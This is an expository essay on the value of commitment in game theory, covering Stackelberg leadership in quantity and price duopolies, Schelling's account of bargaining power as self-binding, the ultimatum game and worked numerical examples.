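# The value of moving first against a predictable best-responder in Schelling's and Stackelberg's models

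## Commitment, best response and the order of moves

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a player can sometimes do better by limiting its own choices. It commits to a course of action, makes sure the other player knows this, and leaves the other player to choose its best response. Heinrich von Stackelberg and Thomas Schelling gave the two classic accounts of this advantage. Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934) describes a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that a negotiator often gets more by making it impossible for himself to settle for less.

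Both accounts have a leader and a follower. The leader commits first, and the follower learns of the commitment before choosing. A commitment is a restriction on a player's own later choices that the player cannot undo, even if it later wants to.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to a player, whether in money, profit or anything else the player wants. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which weight each outcome's payoff by its probability. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what that player expects the other to do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this as doing the best one can with the others held fixed. A player choosing a best response therefore takes the other side's behaviour as given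 and does not try to change it.

A strategy is a plan that covers every situation a player might face in the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for taking equilibria seriously as predictions. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the belief could not last. Myerson also points out that many games have several equilibria, and this argument does not help in choosing among them.

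Bargaining is full of such games. The surplus is what two players can gain together beyond what they would get without an agreement, and Dutta (2023) frames the bargaining problem as how two agents will divide it, and when. Any division that leaves both with some of the surplus is better for both than no deal, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Each side would take a little less rather than walk away, and each knows that the other would too, so, as Schelling observed, the logic of the situation doesn't settle on any one division.

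### A dominated action that pays

Vincent Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) uses a small game to show what commitment can do. The leader picks the row, U or D, and the follower picks the column, L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

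Suppose first that the leader and the follower choose at the same moment. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from U than from D (1 against 0 if the follower plays L, and 3 against 2 if the follower plays R). D is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action does better in every case. The follower can work out that the leader will play U, so it plays L, which gives it 1 rather than the 0 it would get from R. (U, L) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

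Now suppose the leader makes a commitment to D that it cannot reverse, and the follower sees it. The follower would get 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R, and the leader gets 2.

This reasoning is an example of backward induction, which solves a game starting from its last move. It finds the last mover's best response in each possible situation, then takes those responses as given when analyzing the move before. After U the follower will play L, so U is worth 1 to the leader. After D the follower will play R, so D is worth 2, and the leader picks D.

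A player can profit by committing to an action it would never otherwise choose. Against R, the leader gets 2 from D instead of the 3 it would get from U, a loss of 1. But the follower plays R only because the leader has committed to D, and a leader who plays U gets 2 more when the follower plays R instead of L. The leader's net gain from commitment is therefore 1.

Once the follower has settled on R, the leader would still prefer to go back to U, which would bring it 3. As Conitzer points out, a leader who merely says it will play D still has a reason to play U, and the follower foresees this and plays L. The pair (D, R) is the solution of a game in which the leader cannot change its mind, but it is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

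The leader gains from commitment even without randomizing. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the same game, which adds 1 to each of the leader's payoffs, committing to the second row raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3. His claim that a leader limited to deterministic actions captures none of the value of commitment is therefore wrong. A leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, a choice of probabilities with which it plays each action, but most of the gain is available without one.

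In this example, the follower gets 1 with or without the commitment, while the two payoffs together rise from 2 to 3. Commitment can therefore create value without hurting the follower. But when there is a fixed sum to share, the leader's gain has to come from the follower.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game isolates that case. One player, the proposer, names a division of $10. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and there is no second round. If the responder accepts, each takes the share the proposer named. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so the surplus from agreement is the full $10.

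Backward induction starts with the responder. Suppose the proposer offers $1 of the $10. The responder can accept and get $1, or reject and get nothing. How the offer came to be so low does not affect this choice, because the responder cannot change an offer already made. A responder who cares only about the money therefore accepts any positive amount, even one cent. The proposer foresees this, offers one cent and keeps $9.99. At an offer of zero the responder is indifferent, and if the proposer knows the responder will accept even then, the proposer keeps the whole $10.

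That solution depends heavily on how the responder behaves. A best-responder is a follower who always plays a best response to the commitment it observes, without spite, error or regard for fairness. The textbook answer holds for such a player because the payoffs are simply dollars. Schelling noted in passing, as an exception, that the party receiving a final offer might be angry enough to refuse it out of spite.

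The game also shows why Nash equilibrium alone does not determine the outcome. Suppose the responder plans to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less, and the proposer offers $5. Neither gains by changing its own plan, because a lower offer would bring the proposer nothing, a higher one would waste money, and the responder does best to take the $5. The even split is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other division of the $10 if the responder's threshold equals the amount offered. Backward induction rules out the plan to refuse, because a best-responder offered $3 would take it rather than get nothing. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when each player's plan remains a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it does not reach in equilibrium.

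Schelling (1980), in the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the same structure in bargaining between a buyer and a seller. If the buyer can make one final offer, under an extreme penalty for amending it, the seller can only accept that price or forgo the sale, so open-ended haggling becomes a game of two moves.

### What "first" means

The proposer's advantage in the ultimatum game does not come from speaking first. This is easy to see in Conitzer's game, where we can change the order of moves and solve each version by the reasoning above.

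| Order of events | Play | Payoffs (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Both act at once, and neither has committed | U, L | 1, 1 |
| The leader acts first, but the follower cannot see what it did | U, L | 1, 1 |
| The follower acts first, and the leader is still free to choose | U, L | 1, 1 |
| The leader acts first, in full view and for good | D, R | 2, 1 |
| The leader binds itself to D, the follower learns of it, and then the follower acts first | D, R | 2, 1 |
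| The leader binds itself to D, and the follower never learns of it | D, L | 0, 0 |

The leader gets 2 in the two cases where it has bound itself and the follower knows this. In one of those cases the follower acts before the leader, so the order in which the players act does not decide the result. Moving "first" here means being bound, and known to be bound, before the other side chooses. Conitzer writes that any Stackelberg model requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader.

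In the last row, the leader meets only the first condition. It has committed itself, but the follower still expects U, so both get nothing, and the leader does worse than if it had never committed. Schelling called a commitment that the other party cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility".

The roles in the ultimatum game can be reversed in the same way. If the responder commits in advance to refusing any offer below $9, and the proposer knows this, the proposer must choose between keeping $1 and keeping nothing, so it offers $9. The responder is then the leader and the proposer the follower, even though the proposer moves first.

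This commitment is conditional, whereas the commitment to D is unconditional. An unconditional commitment fixes one action, or fixed probabilities over actions, whatever the other player does. A conditional commitment, such as a threat or a promise, fixes a rule that makes one's action depend on the other player's choice. In Schelling's account, an ordinary commitment gives a player the first move, whereas a threat commits the player to a strategy for the second move. A threat also obliges the player to do something that it would prefer not to do if the occasion arose, in this case to turn down $8.

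In both kinds, the leader gives up any further choice and the follower makes the decision that settles the outcome. Schelling described this with a term from accident law. Courts ask which party had the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision. By committing, a bargainer deliberately leaves that chance to the other side, after arranging matters so that the other side will use it in the bargainer's favour.

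### From Cournot to Schelling

Stackelberg's model, the older of the two, grew out of the economics of markets with few sellers. In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed firms that sell the same good and choose their quantities at the same time. Stackelberg's firms also choose quantities, but one chooses first and the other observes that choice before making its own. Hollard (2000) notes in *La théorie de Stackelberg* that Stackelberg openly placed himself in Cournot's tradition. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in praise of the English translation of Stackelberg that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years.

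Schelling came to the subject from bargaining and military deterrence, first in the 1956 essay and then in the 1960 book that includes it. He complained that the game theorists of his day had abstracted away the things such contests depend on, among them communication and the means of enforcing a commitment. Myerson traces this to two simplifications. In 1928 John von Neumann showed how to reduce any game that unfolds over time to a single simultaneous choice among complete plans. Most work in the 1950s went further and used models that record only what each group of players could secure by cooperating. The first simplification already tends to remove questions of timing and information. In the ultimatum game, for example, a table of plans and payoffs makes the responder's threshold of $5 look as solid as any other strategy. The trouble appears only when one asks what the responder would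 do if offered $3.

Myerson credits Schelling with leading John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the two theorists who did most to build the modern theory of equilibrium in the 1960s and 1970s, back to games with an explicit order of moves. The evidence is limited, and Myerson was writing for a conference in Schelling's honour, but it comes from Harsanyi's and Selten's own writings. In a 1961 footnote, Harsanyi answered Schelling's criticism and promised to extend his own theory. In 1964, Selten remarked that the cooperative approach had assumed away problems of commitment. Their joint 1988 book credits Schelling as the first to point out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters. This credit is broadly compatible with Maskin's praise of Stackelberg, because Stackelberg took it as given that one firm moves first, while Schelling thought the most interesting question was whether and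 how a player can get into that position.

Each of the gains above depends on the leader knowing how the follower will reply. In Conitzer's game the leader must be sure that the follower will answer D with R, and the proposer who offers one cent must be sure that the responder will accept. A follower who reasons by causal decision theory, which says to choose the act with the best expected causal effects while holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause, seems predictable in this way. The most a leader can get by committing unconditionally against a best-responder is the leader's Stackelberg payoff, which may be barely better than what the leader would have had anyway or nearly everything there is to share.

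## Schelling on bargaining power as the power to bind oneself

In his essay, Schelling asks how a bargainer could gain the ability to commit that the leader already has in the games above. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he says he first thought of bargaining power as the power to bind oneself in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he hadn't read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work, and wrote the essay after moving to Yale in 1953. It has no theorems and relies on examples such as wage talks, tariff talks and dynamite trucks that meet on a one-lane road.

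### Why a price needs somebody who cannot retreat

Schelling studies the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, such as setting the price of a house with only one interested buyer. He leaves aside the search for deals that make both sides better off.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller would rather keep it than take less than $12,000, a figure Schelling doesn't give. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, so each knows the other could still give way, and neither can convincingly claim that a price such as $15,000 is his limit.

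Yet houses do get sold, so somebody concedes. He concedes because he thinks the other won't, and the other holds firm because he expects the concession. Each man's choice depends on what he thinks the other believes about him. A bargainer can end this guessing, and gain power over the other, by limiting his own choices. If the buyer makes himself unable to pay more than $16,000 and the seller knows it, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

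### The bet on the house

Announcing a limit of $16,000 is not enough, since the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true, because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could make the claim true by moving the business, which might lower the house's value to him to $16,000. But he would then be no better off paying $16,000 than if he had paid $20,000 before the move.

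The better way is for the buyer to bet a third party $5,000, in an enforceable contract, that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house, and to show the seller the contract.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Sale at $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Sale at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

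Any price above $16,000 now leaves the buyer worse off than no sale. The seller can work this out too, so he knows the buyer is not bluffing when he refuses to pay more. Since $16,000 is more than the house is worth to the seller, he accepts it, and the buyer never pays the $5,000. The bet works better than moving the business because it penalizes the buyer only for outcomes he wants to rule out.

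Schelling (1960) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a penalty need not be unlimited but must be large enough to change what the player would do when the time comes. Here the forfeit must be at least $4,000, the buyer's gain from a sale at $16,000. If it were $3,000, the buyer would still come out $500 ahead by paying $16,500 and the forfeit, and a seller who worked this out would hold out for more than $16,000.

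The weak point is the third party. He gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, because the buyer has then kept to the bet. So the seller can offer him, say, $100 to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party is better off taking the money. The buyer can then pay $19,000 without forfeiting anything, and the seller knows it. The forfeit would only move $5,000 from the buyer to the third party, so if all three can talk, they can always agree to cancel it. Schelling's remedies make such talks difficult. The third party could live far away, or the buyer could bet with many people or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

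### A world where the first firm offer wins

Schelling also imagines a society in which commitment has none of these problems. Everyone there treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and each party knows how far the other would go. If the buyer speaks first and says "$16,000, cross my heart", the buyer can no longer accept a counter-offer, and the bargaining is over. Had the seller spoken first and said "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer would have paid $3,000 more.

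If only some people belong to the cult that believes in the phrase, its members beat everyone else at bargaining. A seller outside the cult who says $19,000 is only bargaining, however firm he feels. But if two believers commit to different prices at the same moment, they lose the sale.

Schelling thought it remarkable that the real world has no simple, universal way to commit. People have many methods, but most are ambiguous or only sometimes available. He concluded that the subject is mainly empirical, about who can commit, how, and how surely the other side will understand the commitment.

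### What people use instead of a bet

| Means | Why the bargainer can't easily retreat | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with fixed instructions | The agent has no authority to pay more, and the people who gave the instructions can't meet in time | The other side finds a way to reach them |
| An agent with interests of its own | An insurance company has to keep up its name for going to court | The agent cares more about getting a deal than about its terms |
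| Reputation | Everyone else the bargainer deals with would expect the same concession | The talks or their result stay secret |
| Public opinion | Voters or union members would punish a concession | The two sides agree to keep the public out |
| A principle | Giving way would discredit a rule the bargainer has always kept | The other side shows that the rule permits the concession |

Schelling's union example combines several ways of binding oneself. The union wants $2 an hour and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the firm can afford $2 and that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without losing their posts or their hold on the members, and management faces a strike that the union itself cannot call off. Schelling says only that tying the officials' hands is a plausible purpose for stirring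 up the members, since an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately.

Principles help a bargainer hold a position because a bare number is hard to defend. A union that insists on $2.07½ can't give a good reason for refusing $2.02¼. If it insists instead that wages rise with the cost of living, it can reach the same $2.07½ and have a reason to stay there.

A union that deals with many firms can stake its reputation by saying that a concession to one would hurt it in talks with the others. A firm with one plant and one union can't do this, but such a bargainer can still stake its reputation with the other party to the talks, and Myerson uses a two-round game to work out when that is enough. In the first round, each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. If both are friendly, each gets 30, but a player who switches to aggression gets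 50. In the second round, each player's best response is to match the other, so there is a good equilibrium worth 50 to each player and a bad one worth 20. Suppose both players expect the good equilibrium if nobody was aggressive in round one and the bad one otherwise. A player who is aggressive in round one then gains 20 in that round but loses 30 in the next, so both stay friendly.

If the second round repeated the first game, the arrangement would fail. Both players would be aggressive in the second round whatever had happened in the first, so neither would gain from good conduct in the first. A reputation can bind a player only if later dealings could go either well or badly.

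These devices work only if the bargainer is bound and the other side both knows this and can tell whether the bargainer has kept the commitment. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that countries with sound policies would get larger allotments of aid and the others smaller ones. Because it had not fixed the base figures, nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received more or less than it otherwise would, so the plan was not believable.

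The commitment must also leave the other side better off conceding than refusing. If the seller won't go below $12,000, a buyer who bets that he will pay no more than $11,000 has ensured that he won't get the house. Schelling warned that a bargainer can commit himself to a position the other side cannot accept.

### The last clear chance

A commitment that meets these conditions leaves the other side with what Schelling called the last clear chance. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver sees it, the second driver has to yield. Similarly, when Congress attaches a rider to a bill at the end of a session, it leaves the President the last chance to pass the bill.

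Who has the last chance to avoid a collision can depend on small details. In the book, Schelling discusses Japanese railway strikers who sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 192 trains. An engineer can halt a slow train faster than a crowd can clear the rails, so he has the last chance and uses it. Schelling suggests that the engineer could hand it back to the strikers by setting the throttle for a slow forward speed, climbing down in full view of them, walking through the station, and getting back on when the engine catches up with him. The strikers can defeat this by locking themselves to the track and throwing away the key, provided that the engineer finds out before he leaves his cab.

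### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling reserves the word "threat" for a conditional commitment to an act that the threatener would have no reason to carry out, either before the event or after it. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she is truthfully telling him what she would want to do anyway. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. She needs a commitment to back it up, because once he has ignored the threat she has nothing to gain by shooting, and he knows that.

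A threat that works does the threatener no harm, because it never has to be carried out. The more certain the punishment is, the less likely the threatener is to have to inflict it. The punishment doesn't have to hurt the victim more than the threatener. The driver of a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it. A punishment is too large only if it is so awful that the victim doesn't believe the threat.

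Schelling advises breaking a big threat into small ones. A donor country that threatens to end all aid may not seem serious, since ending it would hurt both sides. If the donor instead cuts aid slightly for each small misuse of funds, the recipient soon learns that it will carry out its threats.

A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and bargainers need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. In the house sale, the bet failed if the seller could get the buyer released from it, but the person who receives a promise should have the power to enforce it or let it go. Schelling's example is the legal right of corporations to be sued, without which they would find it hard to borrow money. A kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner may be unable to do so safely because the prisoner has no way to bind himself not to inform. Schelling suggests,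 as an extreme remedy, that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of his captor, who could then expose him if he informed.

The book concedes that the exact line between a threat and a promise is not obvious, and one of its games shows how closely the two work together. The leader's payoffs are listed first, and the follower moves before the leader.

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
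|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without a commitment, the leader would answer X with A and Y with B. The follower would get 5 from X and 0 from Y, so it plays X and the leader gets 2. An unconditional commitment doesn't help, because the follower plays X against both A and B. If the leader only threatens to answer X with B, the follower gets 1 from X but still 0 from Y, because the leader would still answer Y with B. The follower therefore plays X, and the leader gets 1 instead of 2. To get the follower to play Y, the leader must also promise to answer Y with A. The follower then gets 1 from X and 4 from Y, so it plays Y and the leader gets 4. Schelling compares this to hunting spies, where a government that threatens relentless pursuit must also promise immunity to those who come forward.

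### When strength is a handicap

Schelling claims that strength, skill and intelligence often work against the person who has them in bargaining. He supports this with examples. A man who says he will stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that can't collect its taxes may get aid that a more capable one would not. A threat can't deter someone who is too dull to understand it. Schelling also mentions, secondhand, that some patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate a carelessness about injury that makes them hard to discipline.

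In one of Schelling's games, a player ends up better off because one of his options becomes worse. The payoffs here are illustrative, but their ranking is Schelling's. The status quo is worth 1 to North, and he could make a move worth 2. East can't stop the move, but he threatens to retaliate, which would hurt them both and leave North with 0. North believes him and stays at 1. Now suppose the status quo is worth −1 to North. He would rather move and suffer the retaliation than stay put, so the threat can't deter him. East would only hurt himself by making it, so he doesn't, and North moves and gets 2.

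Schelling is right that a weaker position can be worth more. It is harder to know whether it often is, as he says, because a list of good examples doesn't show how common such cases are. Some of the weaknesses in his own examples do harm. A union that can't bind its members to a no-strike pledge may get no contract, and neither may a contractor who has no assets to pay damages if he loses a suit. Weakness helps if it removes a way of retreating and hurts if it removes the ability to keep a bargain. It also helps only if the other side cares about the result. The government that can't collect taxes gets its aid from donors who would lose something if it collapsed.

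Before the bet, the buyer was in a weak position because the seller knew he could still give way, and a stupid buyer with the same freedom would have been just as weak. The buyer's intelligence did him no harm, and he needed a good deal of it to think of the bet.

### What Schelling leaves unmeasured

Schelling doesn't say what a commitment is worth. He begins from the view that bargaining without commitment has no definite result, so he has no price to compare with the $16,000. He says a committed buyer can bring the price to the point most favourable to himself, but the buyer would get the whole surplus only if he knew the seller's limit and bet on exactly that price. A bet on $16,000 gives him $4,000 of an $8,000 surplus if the seller's limit is $12,000, and $4,000 of a $4,500 surplus if it is $15,500.

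Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, calls Schelling's treatment impressionistic and builds a model of it. Two bargainers each announce the share of a pie they want. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each can stick or back down, and backing down carries a penalty that grows with the amount given up. Suppose each demands 60 out of 100, so that they are 20 apart, and the penalty for each point given up is one point for the first player and three for the second. If the first player backs down, he gets 40 minus 20, or 20, which is better than the zero he would get from a deadlock. The second player would get 40 minus 60, or −20, so she sticks and he backs down.

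Her higher cost of conceding has won her the larger share, but she can't demand as much as she likes. If she demands 90 and he still demands 60, conceding would bring him 10 minus a cost of 50, so her extreme demand commits him to sticking as well. Dutta finds that as both players' costs of conceding rise without limit, only one division remains, provided they never settle for an arrangement that both would want to renegotiate. That division depends on each player's patience and on their relative costs of conceding.

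In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) find that if commitments cost little and never fail, three outcomes remain once they rule out strategies that no sensible player would use. In two of them one player takes everything, and in the third conflict is likely.

Schelling also says little about a follower who doesn't calculate. Besides his passing remark about spite, he concedes in the book that a theory built on rational behaviour might turn out to be a caricature. He does let a player make mistakes in the book, and notes that anyone making a threat must then weigh what he would lose by carrying it out if nobody heeds it. In the game with X and Y, the leader gets 4 if the follower heeds the threat, 1 if it doesn't, and 2 without any threat, so the threat is worth making only if the follower will heed it more than one time in three.

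In the laboratory, leaders seem to demand less than theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first irrevocably set the smallest share she would accept, and the proposer saw this before making an offer. If both cared only about money, she would demand 10 euros and get them. Responders instead asked for about half, or a little more, and were less demanding than proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, who face the same incentive. Almost every pair reached agreement in the later rounds, whereas many offers in the ordinary game were still refused. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. Because most responders asked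 for about half, it is unclear how proposers would have answered a demand for 10 euros.

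## Stackelberg's model and when moving first pays

Unlike Schelling's bargainers, two firms competing in a market reach a definite result even if neither commits. We can therefore use Stackelberg's model to calculate exactly how much a firm gains by committing first and how much its rival loses.

### Two firms that choose quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make. The price is $12 minus $1 for every unit they bring to market, so 8 units sell for $4 each.

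In Cournot's model, both firms choose their output at the same time. If its rival makes y units, a firm making x units earns x × (12 − x − y), which is largest when x = (12 − y)/2. This is the firm's best response, and it falls by half a unit for each unit the rival adds. The only Nash equilibrium is for each firm to make 4 units. The price is then $4 and each firm earns $16.

In Stackelberg's version, the leader commits to x units and a best-responder then produces (12 − x)/2. The price is then (12 − x)/2, so the leader earns x × (12 − x)/2.

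| Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 5 | 3.5 | $3.50 | $17.50 | $12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | $3.00 | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| 7 | 2.5 | $2.50 | $17.50 | $6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | $2.00 | $16.00 | $4.00 |

The leader does best by producing 6 units. It then earns its Stackelberg payoff of $18, and the follower earns $9. The follower would earn only $8 if it kept to its old 4 units.

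The leader gains because the follower responds to its extra output by producing less. Suppose each firm is making 4 units and one considers making slightly more. If its rival's output stays the same, each extra unit brings in about $4 but lowers the price of each of the 4 units the firm already sells by $1, so the firm gains nothing. When a leader adds a unit, the follower cuts back by half a unit. The price then falls by only 50 cents, and the leader comes out about $2 ahead. The gain from each extra unit shrinks as the leader's output grows, because the price cut applies to more units, and it reaches zero at 6 units.

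Leading earns a firm $2 more than simultaneous play, while following costs the other firm $7. Buyers benefit because the price drops from $4 to $3. The leader's commitment raised the players' combined payoff in Conitzer's game, but here it lowers the firms' combined profit from $32 to $27. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) gives general formulas for these profits. With equal costs, the leader earns one-eighth more than under simultaneous play and the follower seven-sixteenths less, regardless of the size of the market.

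### The temptation to cut back

Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader's best response is to make 4.5 units instead of 6, which would raise the price to $4.50 and its profit to $20.25. A follower who expects this makes 3.75 units, its best response to 4.5, instead of 3. The leader's best response to 3.75 is about 4.1, the follower's best response to that is about 3.9, and so on until both are back at 4 units. A leader that can still change its mind when the follower chooses therefore gets the ordinary $16.

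A leader needs only to be unable to cut its output, since it has no wish to make more than 6 units. Saloner (1987) studied firms that produce in two rounds. After seeing what the other made in the first round, each firm can add to its own output but not reduce it. Van Damme and Hurkens report that either firm can end up as the leader in this arrangement, but that intermediate results, such as 5 units against 3.5, are also possible. Ellingsen (1995) found that only the two full Stackelberg outcomes remain if each firm avoids strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, and expects the other to do the same.

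### Two firms that choose prices

Now suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical goods and compete by setting prices. Each firm sells 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. Again there are no costs. A firm's best response is to charge a quarter of the sum of 12 and its rival's price, so it charges 25 cents more for each dollar the rival adds to its price.

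If both firms set their prices at the same time, each charges $4, sells 8 units and earns $32. If one firm commits to a price first, its most profitable price is about $4.29, and the follower responds with about $4.07.

| | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| One firm commits first | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 |

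The leader still gains by committing to a price first, but only 14 cents, while the follower gains $1.15. The leader raises its price because the follower will then raise its own, which sends some customers back to the leader. The follower gains more because it faces a more expensive rival and can still undercut it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, explain why the follower must earn more than the leader when the firms are identical. If both charged the leader's $4.29, each would earn about $33.06. The follower prefers to charge $4.07, so it must earn more than $33.06 by doing so. The leader must earn less than $33.06 because its rival is now cheaper. It still earns more than $32, which it could have earned by committing to $4, since the follower would have replied with $4.

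The leader needs a binding commitment here too. Against a follower charging $4.07, it would rather charge about $4.02 and earn $32.29.

### Which way the follower moves

In the quantity market, the follower makes less when the leader makes more, while in the price market the follower charges more when the leader does. Economists call choices strategic substitutes when a player's best response falls as the other's choice rises, and strategic complements when it rises too. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that the slope of the best response determines whether two similar firms would rather lead or follow.

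A leader chooses its action to move the follower's response in the leader's favor. Firms competing on quantity want their rivals to produce less. When quantities are strategic substitutes, the leader achieves this by producing more, which hurts the follower. Firms competing on price want their rivals to charge more, and when prices are strategic complements, the leader can achieve this only by raising its own price, which benefits the follower.

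The argument also applies outside markets. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann, 2010) sorts games by the slope of the best response and by whether more of one player's action hurts or helps the other. Its examples, taken from earlier work, include contributions to a public good and military spending by enemies.

| | Best response moves against the other's choice | Best response moves with the other's choice |
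|---|---|---|
| **More of the action hurts the other player** | Quantities: the leader makes more, and the follower loses | Military spending by enemies: the leader spends less, and the follower gains |
| **More of the action helps the other player** | Gifts to a public good: the leader gives less, and the follower loses | Prices: the leader charges more, and the follower gains |

If two countries each arm in response to the other's arms, the first mover does well by holding back. A country that commits to a smaller army faces a less heavily armed enemy. The enemy does even better, since it faces a smaller army and can choose its own spending freely. When two donors fund the same cause, the one who goes first also holds back, but at the other's expense. It gives little and leaves the other donor to make up part of the gap.

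Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that when two players are in identical positions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both chose at once. The proof assumes that the simultaneous game has a single symmetric equilibrium, and that a best-responding player's payoff either always rises or always falls as the other player's choice increases. In the quantity market, the follower therefore could not have earned $17, which lies between the simultaneous payoff of $16 and the leader's $18.

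The price market shows why there is a gap. If the leader moves away from its simultaneous choice in a direction that hurts the follower, the follower earns less than its simultaneous payoff. If the move helps the follower, the follower earns more than the leader. The follower earns $33.15 by best responding to a price of $4.29, while the leader faces a price of only $4.07 and could earn at most $32.29 against it. The follower always faces the higher price because its best response never moves as far from the simultaneous price as the leader's price does.

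### Commitments that hurt the leader

In both markets the leader does at least as well as under simultaneous play, because it can commit to the choice it would have made there. This guarantee no longer holds if the leader must commit to a single action but would randomize in the simultaneous equilibrium.

In matching pennies, the standard example, each of two players shows heads or tails. The leader wins $1 from the follower if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium of simultaneous play, each player shows each side half the time and wins nothing on average. If the rules force the leader to commit to heads or to tails, the follower shows the other side and the leader loses $1 every time. A leader who can commit to tossing the coin breaks even on average. According to von Stengel's introductory talk *Leadership Games*, a leader who may commit to a mixed strategy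 never does worse than in the simultaneous game, even when the follower has several best responses.

A leader's choice can also reveal what it knows. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, gives the firms in the quantity market private information about demand, so the follower can learn about demand from the leader's output. The leader cuts its output to make demand look weak and get the follower to produce less. The follower nearly always works out the truth anyway, and in a wide range of cases the leader earns less than the follower. Mailath (1993) studied a market in which only the firm that knows demand can move early. Van Damme and Hurkens report that in the most plausible equilibrium it does so, even where it would earn more on average if both firms chose at the same time.

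Moving first can raise a leader's profit by more when it has more than one follower. If a third firm joins our quantity market and all three choose at once, each makes 3 units and earns $9. If one leads, it again makes 6 units, the other two make 2 each, and the leader earns $12. Moving first raises its profit by a third, compared with an eighth when it had one follower.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that leading never hurts against a single follower, but find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One reason is that a commitment can help the followers coordinate against the leader. Suppose a leader must pay each of two followers $1 if all three show the same side of a coin. If all three choose at once by tossing their coins, they match a quarter of the time, and the leader loses 50 cents on average. The followers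 would do better if both always showed heads, but the leader would then show tails and pay nothing.

If the leader instead commits to tossing its coin, and the followers know it, they can both show heads without fear that the leader will avoid them. They match the leader half the time, and its average loss doubles to $1. Any other commitment is worse for the leader, since the followers would both show whichever side it is more likely to show. The leader was better off without a commitment, when the followers had to guess how it would respond to their plan.

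This problem doesn't arise with a single follower, who has nobody to coordinate with. Two followers may still fail to settle on the same side, so the leader's commitment makes the bad result possible but not certain.

### Which firm gets to lead

So far the rules of the game have determined who leads. Stackelberg saw that firms would compete for the better role, and van Damme and Hurkens note that he thought theory could not predict in general which firm would get it. Von Stengel (2003) drew a similar conclusion from an earlier version of his theorem. Players in identical positions either both want to go first or both want to go second, so it is hard to say how they would settle on an order.

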